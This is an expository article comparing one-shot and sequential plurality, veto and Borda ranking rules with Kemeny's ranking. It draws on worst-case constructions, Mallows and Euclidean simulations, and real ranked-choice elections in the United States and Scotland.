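1. The depth of x on a ballot differs from its depth in the Kemeny ranking by at most the number of pairs containing x that the two rankings order differently. Adding this up over all candidates counts every such pair twice. The candidates' average depths on the ballots therefore differ from their Kemeny depths by at most 2D in total.
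2. One-shot Borda sorts the candidates by average depth, and no other ranking has depths closer in total to those averages. So the Borda depths also differ from them by at most 2D, and from the Kemeny depths by at most 4D.
3. The swap distance between two rankings is never larger than the total difference in depths, so the Borda ranking is at most 4D away from the Kemeny ranking.
4. Its average distance to the ballots is therefore at most D+4D = 5D.

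Boehmer and colleagues asked whether any other rule in the three families has such a guarantee. Small constructions show that none of the other eight does.

If 99 voters rank a>b>c and one ranks c>a>b, the Kemeny ranking a>b>c has 2 disagreements with the ballots. One-shot plurality and instant runoff both return a>c>b, which has 100 disagreements, because no voter ranks b first. Adding more a>b>c voters makes the ratio between their disagreements and Kemeny's arbitrarily large. Reversing the ballots gives the same result for one-shot veto and sequential veto.

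Sequential plurality can produce a ranking with many more disagreements with the voters than the Kemeny ranking has. In an example with 101 candidates and 111 voters, 11 voters put a first and the other 100 put a last. Those 100 split their first places equally among ten candidates, and otherwise all voters agree on the order of the hundred candidates other than a. Candidate a has 11 first places and each of the ten has 10, so sequential plurality ranks a first. Its ranking has 10,450 disagreements, while the Kemeny ranking, which puts a last, has 1,550. The ratio is almost 7, and it grows without limit as voters split their first places among more candidates and the list gets longer. Coombs' rule fails in the same way on the reversed ballots.

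Sequential Borda's failure is more surprising, because it can place a candidate near the bottom even when about 90% of voters put that candidate first. Suppose 19 of 21 voters submit the same ranking of 101 candidates, with t on top, and the other two submit that ranking with t moved to the bottom. When r other candidates remain, t has 19r points and the best of the others has 21r−19, so t leads only once r has fallen to 9. Sequential Borda therefore places t 92nd. Its ranking has 1,747 disagreements with the ballots, against 200 for the Kemeny ranking. One-shot Borda places t tenth and has 353. On the reversed ballots, Baldwin's rule places t tenth although 19 of the 21 voters rank it last. The ratio to the Kemeny ranking's disagreements again has no limit, because one can add candidates and shrink the dissenting minority.

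These are worst cases with long lists, and they don't show which rule comes closest to Kemeny's on ordinary ballots. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) lists algorithms with better guarantees: a deterministic one with a factor of 8/5, a randomized one with a factor of 11/7, and a scheme that comes as close as one likes but is too slow to use. Boehmer and colleagues doubt that the public would understand or accept such algorithms, and expect them to satisfy few of the axioms that scoring rules satisfy.

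## What simulated elections show

Boehmer and colleagues tested how closely the rules follow Kemeny's ranking on ordinary ballots, rather than in the worst cases above. They used computer-generated elections, usually with 100 voters and 10 candidates, and averaged the results over 10,000 profiles for each setting. Sequential plurality came closest to Kemeny's ranking among the plurality rules, followed by instant runoff and then one-shot plurality. Coombs' rule came closest among the veto rules. The three Borda rules hardly differed.

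### Noisy copies of one ranking

Most of the simulations use a model that the statistician Colin Mallows proposed in 1957. It starts from a central ranking, treated as the truth, and each voter independently submits a noisy copy of it. The probability of a ballot is proportional to φ^d, where d is the ballot's swap distance from the central ranking and φ is a number between 0 and 1. If the central ranking is a>b>c and φ is 1/2, a voter submits a>b>c with probability 38%, each of the two rankings one swap away with 19%, each of the two that are two swaps away with 10%, and c>b>a with 5%. With φ = 0 all ballots equal the central ranking, and with φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. The statistical argument for Kemeny's rule is based on the same model.

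Two facts about the model explain most of the results below. First, a voter puts two neighbours in the central ranking in the right order with probability 1/(1+φ), because exchanging them on a ballot changes its swap distance by exactly one. Second, as *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) notes, the chance that the candidate in place j of the central ranking comes first on a ballot is proportional to φ^j. With φ = 1/2, the expected number of first places halves with each place down the central ranking.

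The effect of φ depends on the number of candidates. With φ = 1/2 and 10 candidates, a ballot reverses 7.3 of the 45 pairs on average, or 16%. With 75 candidates it reverses 72 of 2,775 pairs, or 2.6%, so the voters are almost unanimous. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) warns experimenters about this dependence. Boehmer and colleagues avoid the problem with a normalised dispersion from 0 to 1, which sets the average share of reversed pairs directly. At dispersion 0.5 a ballot reverses a quarter of the pairs on average, and at dispersion 1 it reverses half of them. They ran the experiment at dispersions of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

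For 100 voters and 10 candidates, the formulas above give these averages:

| Dispersion | φ | Pairs a ballot reverses (of 45) | Voters who order two neighbours correctly | First places of the strongest candidate | First places of the weakest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 6.75 | 68% | 52 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 11.25 | 60% | 35 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 18 | 54% | 18 | 4.7 |
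| 1 | 1 | 22.5 | 50% | 10 | 10 |

Boehmer and colleagues compared two output rankings by dividing their swap distance by the largest possible swap distance. The result is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for opposite ones, and 0.5 on average for two rankings drawn at random. With ten candidates, each pair that the two rankings order differently adds about 0.02. For each profile, the researchers drew a random order of the candidates and used it to break every tie under every rule, so each rule returned a single ranking.

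### Why plurality benefits from removing winners

When all the voters agree, as in the earlier four-candidate example, sequential plurality returns their ranking exactly. One-shot plurality and instant runoff put the favourite first but order the rest by tie-break. With ten candidates, a random tie-break misorders on average half of the 36 pairs among the other nine, so both rules are at an average distance of 18/45 = 0.4 from the Kemeny ranking.

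The same thing happens in a milder form when voters nearly agree. At dispersion 0.3, the top six of the ten candidates can expect about 52, 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1 first places, and the last four can expect about one in total. One-shot plurality therefore has almost no information about the last four. Instant runoff has to eliminate them before the others, when it has no more information than one-shot plurality.

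Sequential plurality removes the strong candidates first, so the weak ones end up competing only with each other. Under the Mallows model, deleting the strongest candidate from every ballot leaves a Mallows profile of the remaining candidates with the same φ. This is because a ballot's swap distance adds up, for each candidate, the number of weaker candidates placed above it, and the strongest candidate's term doesn't depend on how the others are ordered. In every round at dispersion 0.3, the strongest remaining candidate therefore gets, on average, at least 52 of the 100 first places, and the next one about half as many. In the last round, the two weakest candidates split the ballots about 68 to 32.

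In the simulations, sequential plurality was closer to Kemeny's ranking than the other two plurality rules at every dispersion. At dispersion 0.5, its average distance was 0.004, which is less than a fifth of one pair. From about 0.7 upwards, the three rules' distances from Kemeny's ranking become more similar because the ballots contain little information.

Boehmer and colleagues also compared the three plurality rules with each other and found that instant runoff and one-shot plurality return similar rankings, while sequential plurality differs substantially from both. At low dispersion, much of this similarity arises because both rules used the same tie-break order in the experiment. With separate random orders, their rankings of a unanimous profile would be 0.4 apart on average instead of identical. At higher dispersion, ties matter less, but the two rules are still closer to each other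 than to sequential plurality.

### Borda, veto and points for the top half

The three Borda rules are about equally far from Kemeny's ranking. The distance rises steadily from 0 at dispersion 0 to about 0.1 at dispersion 1, or four to five of the 45 pairs. Deleting a candidate changes Borda scores less than plurality scores, because a Borda score sums nine head-to-head results and a deletion removes only one. Under plurality, a deletion can move half the ballots to other candidates. When voters disagree strongly, sequential Borda and Baldwin's rule differ more from each other than either does from one-shot Borda.

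The results for veto look like those for plurality with the two sequential families exchanged. One-shot veto and sequential veto are close to each other, and Coombs' rule is closest to Kemeny's ranking. This follows from the reversal identity. Reversing two rankings doesn't change their swap distance, so a reversed Mallows profile is a Mallows profile around the reversed central ranking, with the same φ. Kemeny's ranking reverses too. At every dispersion, Coombs' rule must therefore have the same average distance from Kemeny's ranking as sequential plurality, and sequential veto must have the same average distance as instant runoff. Any difference in the data would be sampling error. By the same argument, sequential Borda and Baldwin's rule must tie, because the Borda vector is its own dual.

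Boehmer and colleagues added a fourth vector, called Half, that gives one point to each candidate in the top half of a ballot, rounded down. With Half, the rankings produced by removing winners and by removing losers are equally far from Kemeny's ranking and equally far from the one-shot ranking, although they still differ from each other. Half is its own dual when the number of candidates is even, and nearly so when it is odd.

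They also report that all three Half rules come closer to Kemeny's ranking than any rule based on plurality or veto, and conclude that it helps to let voters distinguish between many candidates. The reported ordering can't hold for nearly unanimous ballots. If all voters submit the same ranking, sequential plurality returns it exactly, while one-shot Half orders candidates within the top five and within the bottom five by tie-break and gets 10 of the 45 pairs wrong on average, a distance of 0.22. At higher dispersion the result is plausible, since a vote that separates five candidates from five others compares 25 pairs, against only nine for a first-place vote.

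### Voters and candidates as points in space

To check that the results don't depend on the Mallows model, Boehmer and colleagues repeated the experiments with a Euclidean model. It places each voter and candidate at a random point in the interval from 0 to 1, or in a square, cube or higher-dimensional cube. Each voter ranks the candidates by distance, nearest first. The model has no central ranking, and voters disagree because they have different positions rather than because they make mistakes. The researchers drew 10,000 profiles for each of eight choices of the number of dimensions, between 1 and 20.

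The order of the plurality rules stays the same, with sequential plurality closest to Kemeny's ranking and one-shot plurality furthest from it. The gaps are widest in one dimension, where sequential plurality is 0.27 from Kemeny's ranking, while instant runoff and one-shot plurality are both at 0.43, not far from the 0.5 of a random ranking. Sequential plurality is also about 0.4 from the other two rules. The three Borda rules are again close to Kemeny's ranking and to each other in nearly all dimensions.

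The following example shows why plurality does so badly on a line. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and five candidates stand at these points:

| Candidate | Position | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 27.5% |
| b | 45 | 20% |
| c | 50 | 5.5% |
| d | 56 | 21% |
| e | 92 | 26% |

A candidate gets first places from the voters between the midpoints to its two neighbours. Candidate c stands in the middle of the line but has close neighbours on both sides, so it gets almost none. The outermost candidates, a and e, get every voter farther out than they are. The median voter is at 50. Between any two candidates, the majority prefers the one the median voter prefers, because more than half of the voters are on the median voter's side of the midpoint. Kemeny's ranking is therefore the median voter's ballot, c>b>d>a>e.

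One-shot plurality returns a>e>d>b>c, which gets nine of the ten pairs wrong. Instant runoff eliminates c, b and e in turn and then puts d ahead of a, so it returns d>a>e>b>c, with seven pairs wrong. Sequential plurality puts a first. As each winner is removed, a's voters move to b, b's to c and c's to d, which gives a>b>c>d>e, with four pairs wrong. All three Borda rules return Kemeny's ranking.

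Coombs' rule does so too, and not only in this example. On a line, each voter's last choice is one of the two outermost remaining candidates, and most voters agree with the median voter about which one. Coombs' rule therefore removes the median voter's last choice in every round and ends up with the median voter's ballot. This is Kemeny's ranking unless the voters split exactly in half at some point. Boehmer and colleagues cite a related result by Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld, that Coombs' rule always elects the Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked. So in one dimension, where sequential plurality has its biggest lead over the other plurality rules, Coombs' rule does even better by removing losers.

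The reversal argument doesn't apply to Euclidean profiles, since a voter who ranks the furthest candidate first isn't a Euclidean voter. Boehmer and colleagues nevertheless found that veto's results on these profiles were similar to its results under the Mallows model.

In Euclidean elections with more than one dimension, the plurality rules disagree with each other about as much as they do on Mallows profiles with dispersion 1. The authors find this somewhat surprising, because those Mallows ballots are pure noise and Euclidean ballots are not. The example suggests that this happens because a candidate's first places in a Euclidean election depend heavily on how crowded the area around the candidate is, so clear information about the voters' positions is of limited use to these rules.

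### How often ties decide

Boehmer and colleagues counted the rounds in which two or more candidates tied. To count ties under one-shot rules, they treated these rules as removing the highest scorer in each round without a recount. With ten candidates and a unanimous electorate, one-shot plurality and instant runoff each have ties in eight rounds. On nearly unanimous profiles, instant runoff still has ties in more than half of its rounds. Sequential plurality has no ties at dispersion 0.3 or below, and its ties become more frequent as voters disagree more. It has the fewest ties of the three plurality rules at every dispersion.

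The table gives the average number of rounds with a tie in elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates. The Euclidean figures hardly vary with the dimension.

| Rule | Mallows, dispersion 1 | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot plurality | about 2 | about 1 |
| Sequential plurality | about 2 | about 0.7 |
| Instant runoff | about 2 | about 1.4 |
| One-shot Borda | about 0.2 | about 0.05 |
| Sequential Borda, Baldwin's rule | about 0.6 | about 0.2 |

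These numbers make the hardness results of the previous section somewhat relevant in practice. With 100 voters, a plurality-based count typically has a tie or two even when the voters disagree as much as they can, so several rankings are often possible. Boehmer and colleagues take this as an argument for sequential plurality over the other plurality rules, because it depends less on tie-breaking. The same argument supports Borda scores equally well. A tie doesn't always matter, though. If two candidates tie for first place under sequential plurality, the loser of the tie-break will often come second anyway.

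### Agreement at the top and at the bottom

A single distance doesn't show where in the ranking two rules differ, so Boehmer and colleagues also computed a *position displacement* for each place. They took the candidate that each ranking has in that place, counted how many places away it stands in the other ranking, and averaged the two numbers. In the 12-voter profile, Kemeny's ranking is c>b>a and instant runoff's is b>a>c. Kemeny's first-place candidate, c, is two places lower under instant runoff, and instant runoff's first-place candidate, b, is one place lower under Kemeny, so the displacement for first place is 1.5.

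The simulations used Mallows profiles with dispersion 0.8, high enough for ties to play no critical role. The average differences in position stay below about one and a half places. All the rules agree more about the top and bottom places than about the middle ones, which is natural because a middle candidate can move in either direction. One-shot and sequential-winner rules always rank the same candidate first, and the difference between their rankings grows from there until seventh place.

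Sequential-loser rules agree most with Kemeny's ranking at the top, and sequential-winner rules agree most with it at the bottom. This holds for both plurality and Borda, and repeating the experiment on ten-dimensional Euclidean profiles gave very similar results. Boehmer and colleagues recommend removing losers to find the best candidates and removing winners to find the worst.

The reason lies in the last rounds. Kemeny's ranking puts adjacent candidates in majority order, because otherwise swapping them would reduce the total distance. Every sequential rule also follows the majority when two candidates are left, and with three or four left its scores still depend on few candidates. These late rounds settle the top places under a sequential-loser rule and the bottom places under a sequential-winner rule. The early rounds, which have no equivalent in Kemeny's rule, settle the other end of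 the ranking.

The rule with the better overall distance isn't necessarily the better one for a particular purpose. Sequential plurality produces the better full ranking, but its winner is the plurality winner. By this measure, instant runoff is better for filling a single post from plurality scores.

### More voters and more candidates

Boehmer and colleagues simulated elections with ten candidates and 25 to 500 voters. On Mallows profiles with dispersion 0.8, the distances between the rules' rankings, and from each of them to Kemeny's ranking, fall steeply as voters are added. These distances must approach zero as the number of voters grows, because the candidates' expected scores follow the central ranking under plurality, veto and Borda. On ten-dimensional Euclidean profiles, the distances hardly fall beyond 100 voters. There the rules tend toward different rankings, and adding voters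 only makes each rule's ranking more stable.

Adding candidates moves all three plurality rules further from Kemeny's ranking, though it affects sequential plurality least. With 100 voters and 75 candidates, there are on average 1.3 first places per candidate, and many candidates have none. Instant runoff and one-shot plurality become more similar to each other, again because they share a tie-break. The Borda rules also generally become more similar to each other as the number of candidates grows, and Boehmer and colleagues suggest the wider range of points as a possible reason. These runs used only 100 profiles for each number of candidates, so they are less precise than the rest, but the order of the rules did not change.

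### Does removing winners find the true ranking?

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Boehmer and colleagues report evidence that "sequentially selecting winners is most suitable to detect the 'true' ranking". Their experiments compare each rule's output with Kemeny's ranking, although every Mallows profile has a known central ranking that could have served as the truth. How much this choice matters depends on the dispersion.

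At dispersion 0.5, the head-to-head majorities of 100 voters almost always agree with the central ranking. By the formulas above, they contradict it on an average of about 0.1 pairs out of 45. Kemeny's ranking is then practically the same as the central ranking, so a rule at distance 0.004 from one is very close to the other. At dispersion 0.8, the majorities contradict the central ranking on about three pairs, so Kemeny's ranking is itself some way from it. A rule that differs from Kemeny's ranking by three pairs could be closer to the central ranking, further from it or equally close. The comparison of top and bottom places used dispersion 0.8, so it shows which rules agree with Kemeny's but not which are most accurate.

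The claim that removing winners works best is also too broad as worded. It holds for plurality, but removing winners has no such advantage with the Borda rules, and removing losers works best with veto. By the reversal argument, sequential plurality and Coombs' rule are exactly equally accurate on Mallows profiles, even when accuracy is measured against the central ranking. Neither removing winners nor removing losers can be better in general under this model, because every scoring vector that favours removing winners has a dual that favours removing losers equally.

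For plurality itself, a calculation against the true ranking supports the claim strongly. Take 20 candidates and φ = 1/2.

1. The weakest candidate comes first on about one ballot in a million, and the second weakest on about two in a million. With 10,000 voters, there is a 97% chance that neither has a first place. One-shot plurality and instant runoff then order them by tie-break, which is wrong half of the time.
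2. Under sequential plurality, as long as the earlier rounds were right, the strongest remaining candidate leads every rival by at least a quarter of the ballots on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray by chance, the probability that a given rival catches up among n voters is at most e^(−n/32).
3. There are 190 pairs of a round's strongest candidate and a rival. With 320 voters, the probability of any mistake in the whole ranking is therefore below 1%.

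The number of voters that sequential plurality needs grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, while the number that one-shot plurality and instant runoff need grows exponentially. Reversing the ballots shows that the number also grows logarithmically for Coombs' rule and exponentially for the other two veto rules.

*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, by Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, proves that a logarithmic number of Mallows ballots is enough for any *pairwise-majority consistent* rule to reconstruct the central ranking, and that no rule can do better. A rule is pairwise-majority consistent if it returns the majority order whenever the majorities form an order without a cycle. Kemeny's rule is pairwise-majority consistent, but none of the nine scoring rules is, as examples in the earlier sections show. Sequential plurality and Coombs' rule also need only a logarithmic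 number of ballots, although they are not in this class, because the Mallows model rarely produces the profiles on which they go wrong.

One-shot rules that give one point to each of a ballot's top k candidates are much less efficient. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, proved that they need exponentially many voters for every k, including one-shot plurality (k = 1), one-shot veto (k = m−1) and one-shot Half. This is because, as in step 1 above, the ranking always contains two neighbours whom nearly every voter places on the same side of the cut. According to *Who is in Your Top Three?* (2019), a polynomial number of voters is enough if each voter's k is drawn at random. On average, a random k gives evenly spaced points for each place, so this is a noisy version of one-shot Borda. The result is a further sign that Borda scores don't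 need recounts to do well.

All of this assumes that voters' errors follow the Mallows model. Mao, Procaccia and Chen ran extensive experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*. They found that noisy human voting can differ from what popular theoretical models predict. The Mallows model assumes that voters confuse neighbouring candidates equally often at the top and at the bottom of the ballot. Sequential plurality orders the weak candidates by the lower parts of the ballots, so it loses much of its advantage if voters fill those in carelessly. Coombs' rule relies on the lower parts from the first round and would suffer even more. The two rules are equally accurate under the model, but an organisation that knows which parts of the ballot its voters fill in carefully has a reason to prefer one of them.

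## What real ballots and past use show

Sports and a few small countries rank by points counted once, and many cities elect by instant runoff, but hardly anyone ranks candidates by repeatedly picking a winner and removing it. On real ballots, most rules usually agree about the winner. The rules that use plurality scores often disagree about the order of the other candidates, while the three that use Borda scores disagree less often.

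### Where organisations use each family

Formula One adds up points over a season, so each race works like a ballot that ranks the drivers. From 1991 to 2002 the first six drivers earned 10, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. From 2003 the first eight earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and from 2010 the first ten earned 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1. One-shot points suit a season because the points a driver has earned never change. A sequential rule would recompute the points from every past race each time it removed a driver.

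Fox and Bruyns give examples from outside motor sport. Voters for baseball's Most Valuable Player award rank ten players, who earn 14, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 point. Nauru elects its parliament with 1 point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. In Kiribati, members of parliament use Borda scores to choose the nominees for president, and voters then choose among them in a national plurality vote. Boehmer and colleagues add the Eurovision Song Contest and a list that combines several university rankings.

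Instant runoff has spread in the United States since 2004 to cities such as San Francisco, Minneapolis and New York and to the states of Maine and Alaska. These elections use only first place, so the rest of the elimination order does not affect who takes office.

Elimination by Borda scores has a shorter record. The University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, held elections with Nanson's method, which drops everyone at or below the average score, or with Baldwin's variant, according to Goto and Nakada, who cite 2025 work by Gruber. Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was too complex. Counting by hand is laborious, since a full table of head-to-head results for ten candidates requires 45 comparisons on every ballot. Computers remove this objection, though voters may still find the method hard to follow.

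Sequential-winner rules have been suggested for uses such as job offers and party lists, but there is no well-documented case of a public body using one. The closest is a procedure from Utah.

### Rerunning instant runoff without the winner

In 2019 the Utah cities of Payson and Vineyard began filling several council seats at once by *sequential ranked-choice voting*. The instant runoff winner takes the first seat and is deleted from the original ballots. A complete instant runoff among the other candidates then fills the second seat, and so on. Some Australian elections had used the method, mostly before 1948. Portland, Maine, used it in 2021 because its charter required every winner to have a majority.

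Like a sequential-winner scoring rule, the Utah procedure removes winners from the top, so it also satisfies independence at the top. It runs a series of eliminations to fill each seat, whereas sequential plurality needs only one count per place. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer described the reverse procedure, nested runoff voting, which eliminates the instant runoff winner on reversed ballots.

McCune, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote*, illustrate the procedure with 10,000 voters, many of whom rank only some of the candidates:

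- 1,799 voters: a>b
- 1,801 voters: a>b>c>d
- 100 voters: a>c
- 901 voters: b>c>a>d
- 900 voters: b>d
- 498 voters: c>b>d>a
- 2,000 voters: c>d>a
- 1,400 voters: d>b
- 601 voters: d>c

Candidate a has 3,700 first-place votes, c has 2,498, d has 2,001 and b has 1,801. Instant runoff eliminates b and then d, and c beats a by 4,000 to 3,700. The Utah procedure gives c the first seat and starts again without c. This time b is eliminated first, and d beats a by 5,399 to 4,601. Sequential plurality instead ranks a first, and once a is removed, b leads with 5,401 votes.

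| Method | Order |
|---|---|
| One-shot plurality | a>c>d>b |
| Sequential plurality | a>b>c>d |
| Instant runoff | c>a>d>b |
| Utah procedure | c>d>a>b |

With two seats to fill, sequential plurality and the Utah procedure elect no candidate in common. The multi-seat single transferable vote elects a and b. It gives a seat to any candidate who reaches a quota, here 3,334 votes, and transfers their surplus votes.

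McCune and colleagues compared the Utah procedure with the single transferable vote by recounting 1,070 Scottish council elections, most for three or four seats. The two methods elected different winners in 485 elections (45%), usually differing by one candidate. They also elected different winners in three of eight Utah elections.

The main reason is that the Utah procedure follows head-to-head majorities. In 1,052 of the Scottish elections, there was a set of candidates, as many as there were seats, who each beat every candidate outside the set head-to-head. The Utah procedure elected this set in 97% of these elections, while the single transferable vote did so in 56%.

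A majority can therefore take nearly all the seats. In the St Andrews ward in 2012, the single transferable vote elected one candidate each from the Scottish National Party, Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. The Utah procedure would have elected three Liberal Democrats and the Conservative. One of those Liberal Democrats, Sangster, had 298 first places in the original count. After the first winner, also a Liberal Democrat, was removed, Sangster began the next count with 608 and won its last round by 2,120 to 1,271. Such a result is reasonable for a shortlist of broadly acceptable applicants, but not for a council meant to reflect the whole electorate.

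### All three families on the same ballots

No published study seems to have applied all three families to the same real ballots. The comparison by Boehmer and colleagues used only simulated profiles, though they note that real profiles often resemble Mallows profiles. Berker and colleagues counted 25 American city elections from 2008 to 2012 with several one-shot rules and with instant runoff. But they split the voters into two random halves and measured how much each rule's two rankings differed, not how much the rules differed from each other.

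In 21 of the 25 elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings for both halves, but not always the same one, and instant runoff was sometimes the least consistent. The sample leaves out ten elections in which every rule was perfectly consistent. For Formula One, the points in use since 2010 gave more consistent season rankings than Borda points. Reviewers of proposals for a radio telescope in Chile each ranked ten of more than 1,600 proposals, and Borda was among the most consistent rules there. Kemeny's rule did notably worse, but the program had only 15 minutes per half to search for a Kemeny ranking.

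A few studies print enough ballots to make the missing comparison directly. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) does so for five races, and *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) does so for a by-election in Perth. McCune and colleagues print the ballots from Genola, Utah. The table ranks the last three candidates in each race. A ballot with only one name counts as a preference for that candidate over the other two, but not as a preference between those two. The number in brackets shows how many of the three pairs are ordered differently from Kemeny's ranking.

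| Election | One-shot plurality | Sequential plurality | Instant runoff | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County 2008 | Bunney>McCarthy>Goings (2) | Bunney>McCarthy>Goings (2) | McCarthy>Bunney>Goings (1) | McCarthy>Goings>Bunney |
| Burlington 2009 | Wright>Kiss>Montroll (3) | Wright>Montroll>Kiss (2) | Kiss>Wright>Montroll (2) | Montroll>Kiss>Wright |
| Perth 2017 | Leitch>Coates>Barrett (3) | Leitch>Barrett>Coates (2) | Coates>Leitch>Barrett (2) | Barrett>Coates>Leitch |
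| San Francisco 2020 | Engardio>Melgar>Nguyen (1) | Engardio>Melgar>Nguyen (1) | Melgar>Engardio>Nguyen (0) | Melgar>Engardio>Nguyen |
| Minneapolis 2021 | Arab>Worlobah>Gordon (1) | Arab>Gordon>Worlobah (0) | Worlobah>Arab>Gordon (2) | Arab>Gordon>Worlobah |
| Genola 2021 | Robison>Hughes>Lundberg (1) | Robison>Lundberg>Hughes (0) | Robison>Hughes>Lundberg (1) | Robison>Lundberg>Hughes |
| Alaska, August 2022 | Peltola>Palin>Begich (2) | Peltola>Begich>Palin (1) | Peltola>Palin>Begich (2) | Begich>Peltola>Palin |

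Across the seven races, one-shot plurality differs from Kemeny's ranking on 13 of 21 pairs, instant runoff on 10 and sequential plurality on 8. The three methods came in the same order in the simulations. But seven races are few, and researchers published most of them because something had gone wrong. Of the 182 American elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied, 181 had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff elected that candidate in all of them except Burlington and Alaska.

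In the Burlington and Perth races, each of the nine rules returns the same ranking as in the 12-voter example from the first section, with Wright or Leitch as a, Kiss or Coates as b, and Montroll or Barrett as c. In both races, sequential plurality ranks the Condorcet loser first and instant runoff ranks the Condorcet winner last.

In the Genola council race, Robison had 197 of the 378 first-place votes, Hughes 93 and Lundberg 88. When the ballots were recounted with Robison removed, Lundberg beat Hughes by 184 to 179 and so won the second seat. One-shot plurality would have given that seat to Hughes.

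If a ballot with one name gives that candidate 2 points and each of the others half a point, Borda scores still follow head-to-head margins. With this scoring, all three Borda rules return Kemeny's ranking in six of the seven races. The exception is Minneapolis, where the majorities form a cycle. Worlobah beats Arab by 19 votes, Gordon beats Worlobah by 73, and Arab beats Gordon by 225. One-shot Borda returns Arab>Worlobah>Gordon, sequential Borda returns Arab>Gordon>Worlobah, and Baldwin's rule returns Worlobah>Arab>Gordon. The winner under one-shot veto depends on how single-name ballots are counted. Gordon comes first if each counts as half a last place for both unnamed candidates, and Worlobah comes first if it counts for neither.

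Fox and Bruyns analyse a 2022 Alaska House race in which the Borda rules also gave different winners. Vance had 52% of the 9,519 first places, but nearly all voters who preferred a rival put her last or left her off their ballots. One-shot and sequential Borda put Flora first, by 11,352 points to 11,259.5, while Baldwin's rule puts Vance first. Fox and Bruyns tested five Borda variants on 421 American elections, and this was the only one in which more than one variant failed to elect a candidate with a majority of first places.

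Voting methods disagree less about who wins than about the full ranking of candidates. Fox and Bruyns cite a 2024 comparison of voting methods on American ballots in which even the two methods that agreed least, plurality and a version of Borda, chose the same winner about 76% of the time.

None of these counts can show which order is right. Kemeny's ranking measures agreement with the voters, and an election has no true order to compare it with. The Burlington ballots show that voters preferred Montroll to each rival, but not that Montroll would have been the best mayor.

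### How often more support would have cost a seat

Researchers have measured how often the winner of a real election would have lost with more support, a failure that every elimination rule can produce. They also count two related failures: elections that a losing candidate would have won with less support, and no-show failures, in which some voters would have got a result they liked better by staying at home.

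| Elections | Number | Winner could lose by gaining support | Loser could win by losing support | No-show failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, one seat, no first-round majority | 182 | 3 (1.6%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Scotland, one seat | 30 | 1 (3.3%) | 0 | 1 (3.3%) |
| Scotland, several seats | 1,049 | 22 (2.1%) | 17 (1.6%) | 38 (3.6%) |

The last row covers the multi-seat single transferable vote, so only the first two measure instant runoff. The three American winners at risk were in Burlington, Minneapolis and Alaska. A later analysis found another in Oakland's 2022 school board race, and *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) identifies these four as the American races with the most such failures.

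The only Scottish case is the Perth by-election. Barrett was eliminated first with 1,733 votes, and Coates then beat Leitch by 2,381 to 2,227. If 151 people who voted only for Leitch had ranked Coates first and Leitch second, Leitch would have had 1,732 votes and been eliminated instead, and Barrett would have beaten Coates.

These rates depend on which elections one counts. A winner with a first-round majority can't lose by gaining support, and Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 American elections besides their 182 had such a winner. Including those elections lowers the rate of the first failure to about 1%. The rate is much higher in close races. An earlier study of 135 California and Burlington elections found one case, which was among the 13 elections that were competitive between three candidates. Simulations of races in which all three leading candidates have more than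 a quarter of the first-place votes give rates from 10% to 51%.

The counts are also lower bounds. With many candidates and incomplete ballots, no known test decides whether a failure is possible, so a program has to search for ballots that produce one. McCune and Graham-Squire ran two kinds of program for several weeks and checked the vote totals of all 1,079 Scottish elections by hand, and they believe they found nearly all the cases. They looked only for candidates who gain or lose a seat, so the rates don't include a candidate who drops from third to fifth place. There are no comparable figures for sequential-winner rules, whose failures affect only lower places.

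A low rate doesn't make a single failure harmless. Burlington repealed instant runoff after the 2009 election.

### Short ballots and other rules

The theorems and simulations above mostly assume complete ballots, but real voters often rank only some of the candidates. In Scotland's three-seat elections, the average voter ranked 2.98 candidates. In its four-seat elections with seven or more candidates, the average voter ranked fewer than half of them.

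Some American cities also limit how many candidates a voter may rank. In 95 of the 182 American elections, the winner's final total was less than half of all the ballots, because many ballots ranked neither finalist. In a 2010 San Francisco race, the winner's final total was 24% of all the ballots.

Short ballots are a bigger problem for a full ranking than for a single winner. Once sequential plurality has removed the favourites, many ballots are empty, so its advantage in the simulations could shrink or disappear in a public election. The method is safer on a committee whose members must rank everyone.

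Voters might also fill in their ballots differently under another rule. In Alaska's August 2022 election, one-shot Borda would have elected Begich. One version gives ranked candidates their full points and unranked candidates none. Under that version, Peltola would have won if about 23,000 of the 47,000 voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had left Begich off. Under the averaged version, which shares the remaining points among unranked candidates, those voters could not have elected Peltola this way, at least with these ballots.

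Alaska also provides some evidence that voters don't react quickly to such opportunities. Three months later, the same three candidates ran for the seat again, along with a fourth who got less than 2% of the vote. Begich, the other Republican, had been the Condorcet winner in August, so Palin's supporters could have helped him by ranking him first. Few seem to have done so, and Palin again finished ahead of Begich, by about 5,000 votes. Peltola won, having gained enough support by then to be the Condorcet winner.
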